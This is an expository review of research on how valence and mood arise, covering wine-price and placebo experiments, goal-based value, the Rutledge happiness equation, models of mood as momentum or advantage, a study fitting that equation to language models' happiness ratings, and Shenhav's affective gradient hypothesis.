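*How context alters value* (Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues, 2017), a replication with 30 people, found that a low price lowered wine ratings more than a high price raised them. People rated identical wines 5.21 on average when they were labelled €18 and 4.19 when they were labelled €3. In a blind tasting a week later, they rated them 5.03. The delay means this baseline may be slightly off, but the gap of about one point between the labels doesn't depend on it. The weighted average can account for the asymmetry if people expected an €18 wine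 to be only slightly better than what they tasted, but a €3 wine to be much worse. Whether people had to pay for the wine made no difference.

Schmidt and colleagues also found that activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, two regions central to valuation, statistically accounted for part of the effect of price on ratings. Among the 17 people who also did a gambling task, price had a larger effect on activity in these regions in those whose valuation regions responded more strongly to winning money.

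Association could explain much of the wine effect. Expensive wine tends to taste better, as Rangel notes, so a high price may work like a tone that comes before sugar water. To separate belief from association, it would help to give people something they have never tried and tell them what it does.

### Placebo painkillers

Placebo experiments come closer to this. *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes* (Botvinik-Nezer, Petre and colleagues, 2024) analysed brain scans from 392 people, the largest sample in any single imaging study of placebo pain relief. Each person received the same cream on different patches of skin, introduced once as a painkiller called Prodicaine and once as a control cream with no effects.

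To strengthen the belief, the researchers then showed participants invented ratings in which earlier volunteers had reported less pain with Prodicaine. They also heated both patches, secretly using less heat on the Prodicaine patch. In the test, both patches received the same heat, between 46.5 and 47.5°C, and the same painful pressure, which had not been used in the training.

Participants rated pain on a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.061 means weak and 0.172 means moderate.

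| Type of pain | Control cream | "Prodicaine" | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.183 | 0.129 | 30% |
| Pressure | 0.134 | 0.097 | 28% |

The placebo cream had no detectable effect on a pattern of brain activity that tracks how strong the painful stimulus is. The data favoured no effect over an effect by 23 to 1 for heat and 28 to 1 for pressure. The cream did weaken a different pattern, which tracks contributions to pain beyond the strength of the stimulus. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues conclude that the placebo mostly changed how the brain evaluated the pain and had little effect on early processing of signals from the skin.

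The placebo cream reduced participants' ratings of both how intense and how unpleasant the pain was. The two ratings rose and fell almost together (the median correlation was 0.96), so they don't support the conclusion that the placebo changed the valence of the pain without changing the sensation. Some participants may also have reported less pain because they thought the researchers expected it, although this would not easily explain the change in brain activity.

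The relief from pressure pain suggests more than a learned link between the Prodicaine cream and milder heat. But that link could have generalised from heat to pressure, and higher expectations of the cream went with greater relief only for heat pain. Because everyone received both the suggestion and the conditioning, this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of belief.

Spisak, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-analytic evidence for distinct neural correlates of conditioned versus verbally induced placebo*, addressed that question by combining data on 409 people from 16 experiments. In five of the experiments, the researchers only told people that the treatment would work. Those people reported 9.2 points less pain with the placebo, on a 100-point scale. In the other 11, which added conditioning, the reduction was 12.2 points. After adjusting for age, sex, pain without the placebo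 and differences between studies, the advantage of conditioning shrank to 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero.

So words alone seem to produce most of the average effect, but the relief varied much more from person to person in the experiments without conditioning. The comparison is between different experiments, not between people randomly assigned to one method or the other, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

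Association plays a role even here. Most adults have taken painkillers that worked, so they may associate the word "painkiller" with relief. But the participants had never used this particular cream, and they connected it with relief because they were told it was a painkiller.

### Value as distance to a goal

Being told something can also change what a person is trying to achieve. Juechems and Summerfield argue in *Where does value come from?* (2019) that goals are themselves a source of value. They begin with what they call the reward paradox. A video game awards points that a learning agent can receive directly as reward, but nature provides no such signal. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace are sensory observations like any others, so the agent has to work out for itself how good they are.

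Juechems and Summerfield accept that evolution built in the conversion from observation to reward for needs such as hunger, but doubt that this explains all rewards. A hamburger is worth less to someone nervous before an exam, and less still to a committed vegetarian. They also point out that people work hard at puzzles and races whose only apparent reward is finishing, and sometimes continue a task knowing that finishing it will leave them worse off.

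Their solution extends Keramati and Gutkin's theory, in which reward is a return towards the body's setpoints. They propose that people also learn setpoints for things like financial security, professional status and moral worth. As with bodily needs, the value of an event is the progress it brings towards these setpoints, measured as the person's distance from them before the event minus the distance after it. This distance combines the gaps on all the dimensions that matter to the person and, in the simplest case, is the straight-line distance.

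Suppose a student who wants to become a lawyer is 4 units short of the exam results she needs and 3 units short of the savings. Her distance from the goal is √(16 + 9), or 5. If a good result reduces the exam gap to 1, the distance falls to √(1 + 9), or about 3.2, so the result is worth about 1.8 to her. If she wanted to become a carpenter instead and didn't care about exams, the same result would be worth nothing to her. Unlike the self-reward for picking the best option in Molinaro and Collins's model, this value comes in degrees and doesn't require her to compare outcomes.

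According to the theory, satisfaction comes from completing a goal, frustration from meeting an obstacle to it, and disappointment from giving it up.

As evidence, Juechems and Summerfield cite taxi drivers who stop work once they have earned a fixed amount, even on busy days when another hour would pay unusually well. They also describe an experiment in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and were paid according to the number of whichever animal they had fewer of. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how far each choice corrected the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. The experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because the payment rule gave anyone who only wanted money a reason to keep the numbers even.

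The main gap in the theory is where goals come from. In standard reinforcement learning, an agent chooses goals for the reward they will bring, which is circular if reward is progress towards a goal. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that basic needs lead to simple goals, which lead to more complex ones, and that friends and advertisers supply others, but they admit they don't know how people arrive at their goals. They also accept that liking alone drives some behaviour, such as taking an extra bite of dessert when full.

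### Choosing the worst

In most choice experiments, people try to pick what they like best, so the most rewarding item is also the one that best serves their goal. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, separated an item's reward value from its fit with the goal by sometimes asking people to pick the worst item.

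Thirty people did the experiment, and then another 30 did it in a brain scanner. They first rated how much they would like to have each product, from 0 to 10. They then saw the products in sets of four. In some blocks of trials they chose the one they liked most, and in others the one they liked least.

A person choosing the best of four items rated 8, 5, 5 and 2 takes the 8, which is 4 points above the average of the others. A person choosing the worst takes the 2, which is 4 points below the average of the others. If valuation regions track how rewarding the chosen item is compared with the rest, their activity should be high in the first case and low in the second. If they track how well the item serves the goal, activity should be high in both.

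The scans supported the second prediction. The better the chosen item served the goal compared with the others, the more active the ventral striatum and ventromedial prefrontal cortex were, and the researchers found no region that tracked the item's relative reward. People usually choose faster from sets of attractive products. They did so here when looking for the best product, but chose more slowly when looking for the worst. The same pattern appeared in a follow-up in which participants received one of the products, so it wasn't just due to the choices being hypothetical.

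A person who stored only one value for each product could still choose the best product by taking the highest value and the worst by taking the lowest, but the brain signal should then keep the same direction under both instructions. A more complex kind of association could store a separate value for each product under each goal, but participants switched goals without having to learn new values through trial and error.

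Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino (2021), in *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior*, tested even less familiar goals. They asked 30 people to imagine they had crashed a cargo plane on a desert island, and to rate how useful 120 items would be for lighting a fire and for anchoring a boat. A wooden chair, for example, is useful for the fire but makes a poor anchor, while a safe makes a good anchor but is no use for the fire. Ratings for the two goals were almost unrelated (r = 0.12).

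The next day, participants lay in a scanner and chose between pairs of items while the goal switched back and forth. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked the difference between the two items' usefulness for the current goal. It showed no relation to their usefulness for the other goal or to the prices participants estimated. Few people have burned their shoes to attract rescuers, so participants could hardly have learned those values by association. They might have learned by association which materials burn, but they had to combine that knowledge with the goal.

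Neither experiment shows that a new goal reverses how people feel about the items. Frömer and colleagues also had people rate how much they liked each set as a whole, and these ratings followed how rewarding the products were, even when the goal was to find the worst one. The valuation regions carried a signal that depended on the goal, but they also tracked the overall reward of each set regardless of the goal.

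This is a problem for treating goal-dependent value and valence as the same thing. The goal-dependent signal may still include some good feeling. Frömer and colleagues point out that an item that clearly serves the goal makes the choice easy and the person confident, both of which feel good. The feeling would then come from choosing rather than from the product.

### How a thought with several parts gets its valence

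If the same object can serve different goals, a thought about it must somehow combine the object with everything else the person has in mind. Byrnes proposes a weighted sum in which each part's weight depends on what the person is paying attention to.

Suppose, as before, that when someone thinks of going to the gym, the New Year's resolution is worth +4 and the cold, noisy room −2. If 80% of the weight is on the resolution, the thought of going is worth 3.2 − 0.4 = +2.8. If 80% is on the room, the thought is worth 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8. The sign changes when the resolution has a third of the weight. A shift of attention can therefore change the decision within seconds, without any learning.

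The sum also gives a valence to plans a person has never considered. Someone who likes the idea of a sandwich for dinner will probably like the idea of walking to a particular café for one, because the new thought contains the old one. This goes beyond associating a feeling with each whole experience, though association can still supply the valence of every part. Byrnes treats careful deliberation as a series of further thoughts, each with its own quick valence, rather than as a different kind of evaluation.

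In many cases, a thought seems to reverse the valence of its parts. For example, the more someone hates a group, the more they enjoy the thought of its defeat. Byrnes notes that anyone can produce more examples with phrases such as "X is about to end" or "X is false".

Adding up fixed, equally weighted valences for the parts of a thought can't always give the valence of the whole thought, whatever numbers are chosen. Take a football fan who is pleased when their own team wins or a rival loses, and displeased when their own team loses or the rival wins. Suppose "own team", "rival", "wins" and "loses" each have a fixed valence. The two pleasant thoughts together contain each of these parts once, and so do the two unpleasant thoughts, so both pairs must have the same total. But the total has to be positive for the pleasant pair and negative for the unpleasant pair.

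One solution is to add a part that represents the combination. Byrnes suggests that a hated group "as the subject of my righteous indignation" can be a positive concept even if the group itself is negative. This gives the right sum but doesn't explain how the new concept became positive.

In June 2026, Byrnes revised his answer to say that an innate social drive overrides the additive guess, so the actual valence need not match any sum. He gives a different account of the thought of avoiding something bad. A driver who is pleased to be avoiding traffic may mostly be imagining clear roads, which are pleasant anyway. Or the driver may switch between imagining the traffic, which causes anxiety, and realising that it doesn't apply to them, which brings relief. Byrnes thinks the relief probably involves innate drives too, but isn't sure of the details.

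If the fan has all four thoughts equally often and the drive makes them equally strong, the best additive guess for each is zero. The guess can't learn to predict the pleasure of a rival's defeat, so the drive would have to supply that pleasure every time. This is possible if imagining the defeat is enough to trigger the drive. Otherwise, it is hard to see what would keep someone working towards revenge for years, since in Byrnes's theory the learned guess makes distant goals appealing. The guess could learn the pleasure if it had a separate part for "rival loses", but then the person would need such a part for every combination that reverses a feeling.

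The drive must also respond to the right people. People have to learn which team is their rival, and an enemy may become a friend without looking any different. An innate circuit can make an enemy's defeat feel good only if the person has learned who the enemy is and that they have lost, and this knowledge reaches the circuit. Supplying it is much the same role that appraisal theorists assign to appraisal.

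## What momentary happiness and mood keep track of

When a person wins a bet, misses a bus and then hears from an old friend, the effects of the three events combine into one mood, and the person can say roughly how happy they are at any moment. In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) proposed a formula for how such effects combine, based on small gambles for money.

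### The happiness equation

On each trial, people chose between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three trials, they moved a cursor along a line to show how happy they were at that moment, which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 100. The equation predicts that score:

Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

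Each sum runs over every trial j, from the first to the present one, t.

- w₀ is the person's baseline happiness in the task.
- CRⱼ is the certain reward, if the person took the certain option on trial j. Otherwise it is 0.
- EVⱼ is the expected value of the gamble, the average of its two outcomes, if the person gambled. Otherwise it is 0.
- RPEⱼ is the reward prediction error, the outcome of the gamble minus its expected value. It is also 0 if the person didn't gamble.
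- w₁, w₂ and w₃ are weights that set how strongly each kind of event affects happiness.
- γ is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. It looks backwards, unlike the γ that discounts later rewards. At 0.6, an event one trial ago has 60% of its original effect, and an event two trials ago has 36%.

Suppose someone has a baseline of 50, weights of 4, 4 and 6 points per pound, and a forgetting factor of 0.6.

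| Trial | Choice and outcome | New effect | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gambles on £2 or £0, gets £2 | 4 × 1 + 6 × 1 = 10 | 60 |
| 2 | Takes a certain £0.50 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 58 |
| 3 | Gambles on £2 or £0, gets £0 | 4 × 1 − 6 × 1 = −2 | 52.8 |
| 4 | Gambles on £0 or −£2, gets £0 | −4 × 1 + 6 × 1 = 2 | 53.7 |

On the second trial, for example, the earlier win still adds 6 and the 50 pence adds 2. By the end, the person is £2.50 richer and has never lost money, but is less happy than after the first trial. Getting nothing lowers their happiness on the third trial, when they could have won £2, and raises it on the fourth, when they could have lost £2.

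Expectations enter the equation twice. Choosing a gamble with a higher expected value immediately makes the person happier, here by 4 points per pound. Once they see the outcome, that same expected value lowers their happiness by 6 points per pound, because it is subtracted in the prediction error. For a given outcome, expecting a pound more therefore lowers happiness by 2 points overall.

Rutledge and colleagues illustrate this with an airline that announces a flight will be either one or six hours late, with equal probability, and then announces that the delay is one hour. If each hour of delay feels like losing £1, the expected value is −3.5 and the prediction error is +2.5. With the weights above, the expected value contributes −14 and the prediction error +15, so the passenger ends up slightly happier (+1) than if there had been no news.

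### How well it fits

In the first experiment, 26 participants each made 150 choices in a brain scanner. Their money grew from £20 to an average of £28.51, but their happiness did not rise. It averaged 60 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that was not statistically significant. On average, the equation explained 47% of the variance in each person's ratings. All three weights were positive on average, and the weight on prediction errors was larger than the weight on expected values. The average forgetting factor was 0.61, so £1 received five trials earlier had 8% of the effect of £1 received just now.

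To test whether people were reporting how well they thought they were doing overall, the researchers showed another group of 22 their running total throughout, including during the happiness ratings. Recent expectations and prediction errors still explained the ratings, and the total had no detectable additional effect once the researchers had accounted for the last ten trials.

A third experiment, with 21 people, hid the outcomes of about half the gambles. Good gambles made people happier even when they never learned the result. When they did learn it, a larger reward raised happiness and a higher expectation lowered it. This is stronger evidence that happiness tracks prediction errors than a good model fit alone. Rewards and prediction errors usually rise together, but only the error should fall as expectations rise.

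Rutledge and colleagues then put a shorter version of the task, played for points, in a smartphone app, where 18,420 players made over 200,000 ratings. The three weights were positive on average in all 92 batches of 200 players, and the pattern held even when the researchers used only each player's first rating. FORRT, which catalogues replications, lists a later preregistered test by Vanhasbroeck and colleagues as mostly confirming the results. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (2026) fitted the equation, with an added term for gradual drift, to four more datasets. This version explained 47% to 69% of the variance, and prediction errors again outweighed expected values.

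The finding that older outcomes affect mood less is less secure. *The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood* (2021) reports that early outcomes affected mood more than recent ones in its tasks. It proposes that people form expectations by averaging past outcomes, and that their mood depends on the sum of those expectations. After three outcomes, the first has made up all of the first expectation, half of the second and a third of the third, for a total weight of 1.83. The second outcome has a total weight of 0.83 and the third 0.33. In Rutledge and colleagues' task, the screen showed every gamble's possible outcomes, so people didn't need past trials to know what to expect.

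The researchers also don't explain w₀, the baseline they fit to each person, so the equation doesn't account for why some people are generally happier than others.

### Surprise about winning and surprise about the prize

People had nothing to learn in those gambles because they could see the odds. In ordinary life, a surprise also gives people information. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) designed a task that separates the pleasure of an unexpectedly large prize from the surprise that teaches a person something.

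Seventy-five people repeatedly bet on one of two racing cars. They could see how many points each car would earn them if it won, but these amounts varied at random and were irrelevant to later races. They had to learn from experience which car was more likely to win. In a stable version of the task, one car won 80% of the time throughout. In a volatile version, the two cars swapped their chances of winning every 20 races.

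Suppose someone believes their car has a 0.8 chance of winning, and it wins. The probability prediction error is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, whatever the prize. The reward prediction error depends on the size of the prize. It is 10 − 8 = 2 for a prize of 10 points, and 80 − 64 = 16 for a prize of 80 points. Only the probability prediction error helps the person bet better next time.

Happiness followed the probability error more closely than the reward error. With one kind of error in the equation, the probability version explained 50% of the variance in the stable task and 44% in the volatile task, compared with 38% and 39% for the reward version. The best version with a prediction error combined the probability error with the estimated chance of winning, and explained 58% in the stable task and 62% in the volatile one. The size of the prize didn't help to explain people's happiness, but it did influence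 their bets. When the less likely car had the higher expected value, they bet on it 61% of the time in the stable task and 76% in the volatile one.

"Learning" may be too strong a word for what did explain it. A simpler equation that only counts recent wins and losses, and ignores expectations altogether, fitted slightly worse in the stable task and slightly better in the volatile one. Some algebra shows why. If P is the estimated chance of winning, and "win" is 1 or 0, the combined effect of one race is:

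w_P × P + w_PPE × (win − P) = w_PPE × win − (w_PPE − w_P) × P

If the two weights are equal, P drops out and only winning matters. In the stable task the average weights were 0.74 and 1.32, so expectation had a moderate negative effect. In the volatile task they were 0.94 and 1.14, so expectation had little effect. Blain and Rutledge suggest that people had no firm expectations just after the cars swapped.

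The experiment is good evidence that the size of a reward does not always affect happiness. It is weaker evidence that happiness tracks learning, because people were also trying to win and might have enjoyed winning regardless of what they learned from it. Blain and Rutledge predict that prize size would affect happiness in a task where people had to learn about prizes. Testing this prediction would help to decide between the two explanations.

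Happiness also didn't adapt to volatility the way learning did. People's learning rate rose from 0.16 in the stable task to 0.47 in the volatile one, since old races are a poor guide when the odds keep changing. If mood worked the same way, the influence of past races on it should have faded faster in the volatile task. But the forgetting factor stayed about the same (0.59 and 0.63), and people whose mood reflected the past for longer in one task tended to show the same pattern in the other.

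Other researchers have applied similar models to events without a cash prize. *Neuro-computational account of how mood fluctuations arise and affect decision making* (2018) reports that people's mood was higher during stretches of a quiz when they were told more often that they were right. Chew, Blain and colleagues (2021) use such a model in *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward* to measure how much people value experiences like playing an instrument without mistakes.

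### Momentum, advantage and improving prediction

The happiness equation describes ratings without explaining why anyone should have moods. Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, propose that mood keeps a running average of recent prediction errors, which shows whether things are getting better or worse. They point out that even the certain rewards and expected values in the happiness equation could reflect a kind of surprise, since a person may be offered better or worse options than usual. If r is the reward, v the reward expected and m the mood, then after each event:

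m becomes m + η′((r − v) − m)

The rate η′ sets how quickly mood changes. If η′ is 0.5 and mood starts at neutral, two pleasant surprises of size 4 raise mood to 2 and then 3, and an event that goes as expected brings it back to 1.5. Mood stays good while rewards rise steadily, because expectations keep lagging behind, but returns to neutral when rewards are high and constant, because expectations catch up. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* (2026) describes this mathematically as mood in such models converging on the rate at which the availability of reward is changing.

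Bennett, Davidson and Niv (2021), in *A model of mood as integrated advantage*, replace the prediction error with the "advantage" of an action, meaning how much better it is than what the agent would get on average in that situation:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

m becomes m + η′(A − m)

Q(s, a) is the reward an agent can expect after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the average over the actions the agent might take there. If someone cycles to work half the time and takes the bus the other half, and cycling is worth 10 to them and the bus 6, the situation is worth 8. Cycling therefore has an advantage of 2 and the bus has an advantage of −2. When people see only the outcome of what they chose, their prediction error is an estimate of the advantage, so this account and the momentum account largely agree. They differ when people also find out what another choice would have brought.

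The third account leaves reward out of the formula. It comes from the free-energy principle, a theory in which perception, learning and action all serve to reduce a quantity called free energy. Roughly, free energy measures how badly the brain's model of the world accounts for what the senses report. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, define valence as the speed at which free energy falls:

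valence = −dF/dt

If free energy falls from 8 to 5 in one unit of time, valence is +3. If it later stays at 1, valence is 0, even though the model now predicts much better. Joffily and Coricelli also use the rate at which this speed changes to explain hope, fear, disappointment and relief. On their account, when sensations increasingly violate expectations, valence turns negative, which makes the agent learn faster.

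Unexpected wins seem to contradict the free-energy account, because they are pleasant even though the person failed to predict them. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* (2022) notes that perception experiments link good feelings to successful prediction, while gambling experiments link them to outcomes that are better than predicted. Defenders of the account can reply that it treats desired states as a kind of expected state, so a win brings the world closer to what the agent "expects" in that sense. This answers the objection but makes the account harder to test, because researchers must first specify how strongly the agent expects to win.

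The three accounts make different predictions about mood in some simple cases:

| Case | Momentum | Advantage | Falling free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward is high, constant and fully expected | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| The option not chosen turns out to have paid more | No change | Worse | Depends on what the agent expected |
| A bonus arrives that any choice would have brought | Better | No change | Depends on what the agent expected |
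| A confusing pattern starts to make sense, with no reward | No change | No change | Better |

In the 2026 experiment by Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues, people chose between pictures that paid out money. How they felt depended partly on comparison with the option they had not taken, which favours the advantage account in the second case.

In the first case, all three accounts predict a neutral mood. Someone who steadily has everything they care about would feel no better than someone who is used to having very little, apart from differences in baseline. If any of the three is right, mood is a better guide to whether a person's life is improving by their own standards than to how good it is.

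Several theorists have combined or extended these ideas. Hesp and colleagues took up the free-energy approach in 2021, and *Beauty and Uncertainty as Transformative Factors* describes a version in which valence reflects confidence in one's own model of the world. *How mood tunes prediction* combines this approach with Eldar and colleagues' proposal, treating mood as the momentum with which errors are shrinking or growing. In *Geometric Hyperscanning of Affect under Active Inference*, Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2025) multiply each error about oneself by how much the situation matters to one's identity, then add a share of the valence remembered from similar situations. For example, a politician would feel worse about giving a bad speech than about cooking a bad meal. This fits everyday experience, but nobody yet knows how to measure the quantities it adds.

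### How mood changes learned values

Eldar and colleagues think mood helps an animal to learn when the sources of reward change together. If the weather improves and every tree in a valley bears more fruit, an animal that learns about each tree separately will be slow to notice. In their model, a good mood makes each reward seem larger than it is:

v becomes v + η(r + f × m − v)

The learning rate is η, and f sets how strongly mood affects the perceived reward. Suppose an animal expects 10 fruits from each of four trees, and each now has 14. Let both rates be 0.5 and f be 1. Without mood, the animal's first visit to each tree would raise its expectation for that tree to 12. With mood, its expectation for the first tree still rises to 12, but the surprise raises its mood to 2, so its expectation for the second tree rises to 13. Its expectations for the third and fourth trees rise to 13.5 and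 13.75.

The same mechanism then makes the animal overestimate the first tree. When the animal returns there, its mood is 3.75 and it finds two more fruits than it expected, so its expectation rises to about 14.9. The tree still has only 14 fruits, so the third visit will be disappointing even though the tree hasn't changed.

Eldar and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which Eldar and Niv tested how mood affects learned values. People first learned by trial and error about one set of slot machines. They then won or lost $7 on a single spin of a wheel of fortune, and learned about a second set of machines with similar chances of paying out. Finally, they chose between machines from the two sets.

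Among people who reported unstable moods (28 in each group), those who had won the spin were happier and later preferred the second set of machines, which they had played in a good mood. Those who had lost preferred the first set. In a smaller group who had brain scans, the striatum's response to rewards from the second set also depended on whether they had won or lost the spin.

The spin had nothing to do with the machines, so the experiment shows that a mood from one source can change how much people value something else. Russell's example of the cheerful person who overrates a new acquaintance is similar, but here the distortion affected what people learned and, later, what they chose. Anyone who inferred from those choices which machines paid better would be misled. The spin also fits poorly with a strict reading of the advantage account, because no choice could have changed its result.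 People may treat any surprise as a rough sign of how well they are doing, which would explain why the spin affected their mood.

If mood affects how good rewards seem too strongly, it could produce a cycle. Good surprises improve mood, which makes later rewards seem better than they are and pushes expectations too high. Rewards then fall short of those expectations, mood drops, and the same process runs in reverse. Eldar and colleagues suggest that this cycle might contribute to the mood swings of bipolar disorder, which could continue even if events were no better or worse than before.

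They also suggest how low mood could persist. Suppose good outcomes of +1 and bad ones of −1 are equally common, but a person learns at a rate of 0.2 from pleasant surprises and only 0.1 from unpleasant ones. Their expectation, v, stops moving on average when 0.2 × (1 − v) equals 0.1 × (1 + v), which happens when v is 1/3. Since the true average is 0, this person is too optimistic, and outcomes fall short of their expectations by an average of a third of a point. The calculation shows that this pattern is possible, but not how often it explains depression.

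### Language models' happiness ratings

In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (January 2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues gave four OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) a text version of the gambling task. Each model completed 30 sessions of 90 choices and rated its happiness from 0 to 100 every two or three choices. The researchers fitted the happiness equation to these ratings and to those of 747 people.

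Across people and models together, the equation explained about 65% of the variance. The weights on certain rewards, expected values and prediction errors did not differ significantly between people and any of the models. All four models had a higher baseline than people, and past outcomes affected the ratings of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for longer.

Prediction errors mattered more in some groups than in others, which the pooled figure does not show. Wang and colleagues compared the equation with a simpler one that uses only the rewards received. On a standard measure that penalises extra parameters, the full equation was better by a total of 1,831 points for the people and 146 for GPT-4.1, but the groups were very different sizes. The average advantage was about 2.5 points per person and, per session, about 4.9 for GPT-4.1, 3.2 for GPT-4 and 1.1 for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4o, the simpler equation did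 very slightly better.

Wang and colleagues describe the results as part of an emerging "psychology of machines", but a model that had learned how people describe their feelings could produce ratings that fit the equation whether or not it had any state resembling a mood. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, including many descriptions of people delighted by a lucky win or crushed by a near miss. Each session also gave the model the stakes and outcomes in plain text, which is all it would need to predict what a person would probably report. Wang and colleagues don't list this alternative explanation among the limitations of their study.

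The fit shows that, for three of the four models, ratings depend on expectations in roughly the way people's do, which helps predict what a model will write. The differences from people's ratings could come from inaccurate imitation, or from training a model to sound helpful and cheerful, which could raise its baseline, so they don't show that the ratings reflect something of the model's own.

Human ratings are also only reports, but researchers have connected them to brain activity and choices. In the scanner experiment, activity in the ventral striatum during the gambles predicted later happiness ratings, although it didn't statistically account for the effect of the gambles on happiness. Eldar and Niv's wheel of fortune changed people's later choices.

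A comparable experiment on a language model would give it an unrelated win or loss, then test whether it overvalues options it learns about afterwards. A positive result could still be imitation, since the training text includes stories about people whose moods distort their judgment. It would help to find an internal state that changes after recent surprises, then alter it directly to see whether both the ratings and the learned preferences shift. As a first step, Wang and colleagues suggest using interpretability tools to look for the internal features behind the ratings.

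## Whether valence decides what we choose

In Eldar and Niv's experiment, people who won a lucky spin later preferred the slot machines they had played in a good mood. Feelings can therefore influence choice, but most theories of decision-making give them a minor role. In those theories, the brain estimates how much reward each option will bring and picks the best, while feelings are a by-product of the estimates, one input to them, or a competing system that sometimes interferes.

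In *The affective gradient hypothesis* (2024), the psychologist Amitai Shenhav argues that affect is the only kind of value that drives motivated behaviour, from sudden impulses to careful plans, and that there is no separate, "cold" estimate of value.

### The affective gradient

According to Shenhav, people constantly think of states they might end up in, and each thought comes with a feeling. Together these feelings form a gradient that people follow, acting to reach the states they expect will feel better and avoid those they expect will feel worse.

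It may seem that feelings are too rare to guide everything people do. But Shenhav uses "affect" for mild and fleeting feelings as well as strong ones, such as a moment's dread at the thought of having left one's coffee at home. It may also seem that feelings are too automatic to guide something as complex as writing a grant application. Shenhav's answer is that a feeling belongs to a thought, and people can call up thoughts deliberately. The account rests on five principles:

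- Every state a person can think of has affective features, including a valence and a level of arousal.
- A state evokes its feeling whether the person is in it, remembers it or imagines it.
- Something outside can bring a state to mind, as when a poster reminds someone of a restaurant, or the person can search for it deliberately, as when running through the options for dinner.
- Several states can evoke feelings at once, or in quick alternation.
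- The more easily a state comes to mind, the more salient its feeling. Outcomes that seem unlikely or far off therefore have less influence.

Shenhav's main example is a person with a grant deadline. They may think of winning the grant, missing the deadline, their growing hunger, and an email that has just arrived. Each thought brings to mind actions that would make the state it represents more or less likely. Shenhav gives no equation, but a simple version would multiply how good or bad each state would feel by its salience and by how much an action changes its probability. Suppose the person is deciding how to spend the next hour.

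| State | Feeling | Salience | Effect of writing on its probability | Effect of email on its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning the grant | +10 | 0.2 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Missing the deadline | −8 | 0.9 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Reading the new email | +2 | 0.8 | 0 | +1 |

Writing scores 0.1 + 2.16 = 2.26, and email scores −0.72 + 1.6 = 0.88, so the person writes. Almost all the motivation to write comes from the deadline rather than the grant itself. If the deadline were a month away and its salience only 0.2, writing would score 0.58 and email 1.44, and the person would read the email even though their opinion of the grant was the same.

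The hypothesis also suggests where goals come from, a question that Juechems and Summerfield left open. Most models of self-control start with a goal and explain how people pursue it. Shenhav instead treats a goal as just a pattern in what a person does while certain feelings are salient. The grant writer keeps writing because stopping would feel worse, and stops for lunch when hunger becomes more salient.

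This comes close to motivational hedonism, which holds that people ultimately act only to gain pleasure and avoid pain. But Shenhav accepts that some people may prefer serenity to elation and choose hiking over skiing.

If valence decides what we choose, how people expect to feel should predict their choices better than the objective size of the rewards does. It should also predict whether participants in an experiment choose carefully, rather than pressing buttons at random or walking out. Self-control should depend on how strong and salient the competing feelings are, so it could be explained without a contest between a present self and a future self. Regret should depend on each option a person gave up, not only on the gap between the chosen option and the best alternative.

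### Evidence that feelings guide choice

Shenhav cites research on the affect heuristic, which is what the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues call people's tendency to judge things by how they feel about them. People who like a technology tend to rate its benefits as high and its risks as low, although risky technologies often have large benefits. In one experiment, Slovic's group told some people that the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power were high. These people tended to lower their estimates of its risks, though they had learned nothing about them. Feeling better about the technology would explain both judgments. But a theory in which feelings are one input to an estimate of value that is not itself a feeling would predict the same result.

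Expected feelings also seem to matter outside the laboratory. *Positive anticipated affective reactions increase pro-environmental behavior* (2025) followed people over time, measured separately how good and how bad they expected to feel about acting in environmentally friendly ways, and linked good expected feelings to later behaviour. The study also measured earlier behaviour, so it could account for people who already acted this way, but not for everything else that might affect both feelings and actions.

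Two brain regions, the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, respond to food, money, attractive faces, consumer goods, social gains and moral outcomes. Sripada (2026) points out in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* that their activity rises with the expected value of these things and predicts how people will trade one for another. This suggests a common currency, a single internal scale on which the brain could compare unlike goods, but it doesn't show that the scale measures feeling. Sripada deliberately leaves the connection to pleasure open. In their experiment on choosing the worst product, Frömer and Shenhav also found that activity in these regions tracks how well an item serves the current goal, which can differ from how much a person likes it.

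Two recent experiments come closer to a direct test. Payments and feelings usually go together, so Parr and colleagues designed their third study, with 421 people, to separate the effects of the two on choice. Before each choice between two pictures, a box on the screen showed an amount between a $2 loss and a $2 win. Half the time, people received the amount in the box whatever they chose. Otherwise they received the outcome of the picture they chose, which was a gain of 5 cents, a loss of 5 cents, or nothing. The same outcome felt worse if the box had shown a large win, because people had just missed it.

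People later avoided pictures whose outcomes had arrived alongside large amounts in the box, although the box had nothing to do with the pictures. In the third study, where all the pictures paid the same on average, past feelings predicted choices more strongly than past payments did, with standardised effects of 0.51 and 0.29. Payments had the larger effect in the first two studies (0.71 against 0.20, and 1.59 against 0.42), but some pictures in those studies paid more than others, so the third study gives a fairer comparison.

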